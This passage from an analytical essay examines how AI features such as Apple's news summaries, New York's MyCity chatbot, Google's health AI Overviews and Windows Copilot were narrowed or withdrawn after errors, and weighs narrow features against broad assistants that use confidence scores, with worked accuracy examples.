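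Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that firms have no systematic way to guarantee that without human oversight. A zero-risk rule would therefore amount to a permanent ban. That may be reasonable for headlines, but applied to other features, the rule would also block some whose benefits far exceed their harms.

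Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users could now choose which app categories to include, and each news summary carried the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", as MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports. Those who turned on news summaries also saw a red warning that summarizing "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

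The evidence that accuracy improved is thin. Apple said little about what it had changed. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week but couldn't recall any since the feature returned, and had found no reports of new controversies. But a reader who sees only the summary will miss many errors.

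AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's summarizing model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios and found that it invented an association in 15% of them. A Google model about a third of its size did so in 6%. Ambiguous text makes this mistake more likely, so the rate for ordinary headlines is probably lower. But the model could still add claims that weren't in the text, the kind of error that led Apple to withdraw the feature.

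### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Its subject was narrow, but its mistakes could lead owners to break the law. In 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, found that it presented illegal practices as legal. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, told businesses they could refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

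Around that time Kevin Kim, the city's small-business commissioner, told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The city kept the chatbot running after the errors came out. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city added a disclaimer telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. The disclaimer undercut the chatbot's purpose, because an owner who asks whether a shop may refuse cash wants to know what the law is.

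In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope to include general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable that summer. It had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that the city's own staff said it should have answered. Auditors asked the same question about business trash twice and got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the response.

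The city and the Comptroller disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's performance:

| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% | 84.8–92.7% | The city left some questions out of its total |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The city counted users who gave no rating as satisfied |

The auditors were right that a user's silence doesn't mean the user was satisfied. But their 71% comes from only 70 ratings, in two months when users asked more than 2,200 questions. People who rate a chatbot may also be unusually annoyed with it. Neither figure is a good substitute for having experts check a random sample of answers.

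The auditors' accuracy range is close to the 90% that GDS reports for GOV.UK Chat, although one government ended its product and the other expanded access. The figures aren't comparable because each depends on what the graders accept as accurate. A published average also leaves out how much harm the errors cause, which was the main problem in New York.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4 and now sends visitors to its main website. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirms the removal but gives no figures on what business owners have used since. Without such figures, the city can't know whether business owners now get better answers.

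A narrower design might have kept some of the benefit. The chatbot could have found the right permit form or the page with the current minimum wage, and referred questions about legality to city staff.

### Removals at Google and Microsoft

In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overview summaries from some searches about liver tests. The *Guardian* had found that the summaries listed normal ranges without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that searches for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests" no longer produced a summary.

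Google removed AI summaries for particular phrases but kept them for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice*. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that the *Guardian* found slightly reworded versions of the same searches could still produce a summary. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context.

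Removing the two phrases addressed only two searches, but the problem affected any question whose answer depends on facts about the patient that the search doesn't include. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service rules out this kind of repair for its own assistant. It says fixes aimed at specific questions don't work across hundreds of thousands of pages, so every improvement has to apply generally.

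Microsoft scaled back Copilot, its AI assistant, in Windows more to reduce clutter than to address errors. In March 2026 Pavan Davuluri, who runs the Windows business, announced that the company was removing "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad, according to a TechNewsWorld article that quotes his post. The announcement followed months of complaints about buggy updates and unwanted AI features, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026).

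Taking a button out of Notepad doesn't make Copilot more accurate or limit what it can do elsewhere. It may still be the right decision, because a feature few people want brings little benefit to make up for its errors and the space it takes up. To find out whether the change helped, Microsoft could measure how often people used Copilot in each app and kept its output, then check whether those people opened Copilot another way after the button was removed.

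### What narrowing costs

The most direct drawback of a narrow feature is that it leaves some users' needs unmet. Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the assistant can't offer. GDS plans to connect users to the right department within the same conversation, but in March 2026 it described this as a longer-term aim.

People whose questions the feature doesn't answer may ask a general assistant instead. In Ofcom figures cited by the Government Digital Service (GDS), 54% of UK adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. GDS says its assistant answers questions about government more accurately than widely used consumer assistants. If so, some of the people whose questions it doesn't answer will get a worse answer elsewhere, without links to the official guidance.

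In the lease example, suppose the charity's feature declines the question about clause 9, and the tenant asks a general assistant instead, one that runs on the same model and is also right 70% of the time. The tenant is as likely to get a wrong answer as if the feature had answered, but the charity's measured error rate falls because it doesn't count the assistant's mistakes.

Separate tools also take effort to find and learn. New York promised that the wider MyCity project, which included the chatbot, would be a "one-stop shop", but the Comptroller found that it mostly sent people to existing websites. Someone who rents out a room may not know whether to ask a housing tool or a tax tool about the income. If each tool gives only part of the answer, the user has to combine the parts and may miss a rule that neither tool mentions.

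Limits also go out of date as models improve. In the worked example, legal questions need 83% accuracy. Suppose a new model gets 88 of 100 test questions right. Its true accuracy could still be as low as 80%, so the charity should test more before widening the scope. If the model gets 352 of 400 right, also 88%, its true accuracy could be as low as about 84%, which is high enough for legal questions to qualify. A charity that never repeated the test would keep turning tenants away from a feature that could now help them.

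### The case for one broad assistant

A maker could instead offer one assistant for all subjects and show users how far to trust each answer. People then wouldn't have to know which tool covers their problem. The Government Digital Service (GDS) illustrates its app with the question "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?", which involves childcare, benefits and parental leave. A narrow feature for any one of these would leave out most of the answer. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) sets out a plan to make the assistant available across the whole website, wherever users need it.

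A broad assistant also lets its maker see what people want. A button that only accepts leases gives tenants nowhere to type the question about Ohio law, so its maker may not learn that hundreds of them would have asked it.

The best argument is that a confidence score can separate requests of the same type by how likely the model is to get them right, while a scope limit treats them all alike. Suppose a score divides the 200 legal questions into 120 that the model gets right 90% of the time and 80 that it gets right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70%. If the assistant answers only the first group, each answer is worth $80 more on average than declining, for a total gain of $9,600. Answering all 200 loses $32,000, and declining them all gains nothing.

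But with a weaker score, the model might be right on 75% of the first group and 62.5% of the second. Overall accuracy would again be 70%, but neither group would reach the 83% needed. The assistant should then decline all the legal questions, just as a narrow feature would. Whether a broad assistant is better therefore depends on how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones for each type of request. A score that works for dates may fail for legal questions.

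Users also have to notice the signal. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether a winter heating payment had to be repaid. The reply began with a confident "No", which was right only if the person's total taxable income was £35,000 or less. The advice to check came later in the reply, so someone who read only the first line could have missed it. A better reply would have begun by asking about other income.

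GOV.UK Chat combines the two strategies. It covers many subjects but uses a restricted set of sources, links each answer to the guidance, and gives a partial answer when the guidance doesn't cover the whole question.

The charity could find out which strategy suits its legal questions without putting tenants at risk. The feature would keep declining these questions and sending tenants to the adviser. With the tenants' permission, the model would also answer the questions in the background, without anyone relying on its answers. After 400 questions, the charity could compare the model's answers with the adviser's and have a second expert review the disagreements. It would then know whether the model's overall accuracy was above 83% and, if not, whether it could use the confidence score to select a group of questions on which the model's accuracy was above 83%.
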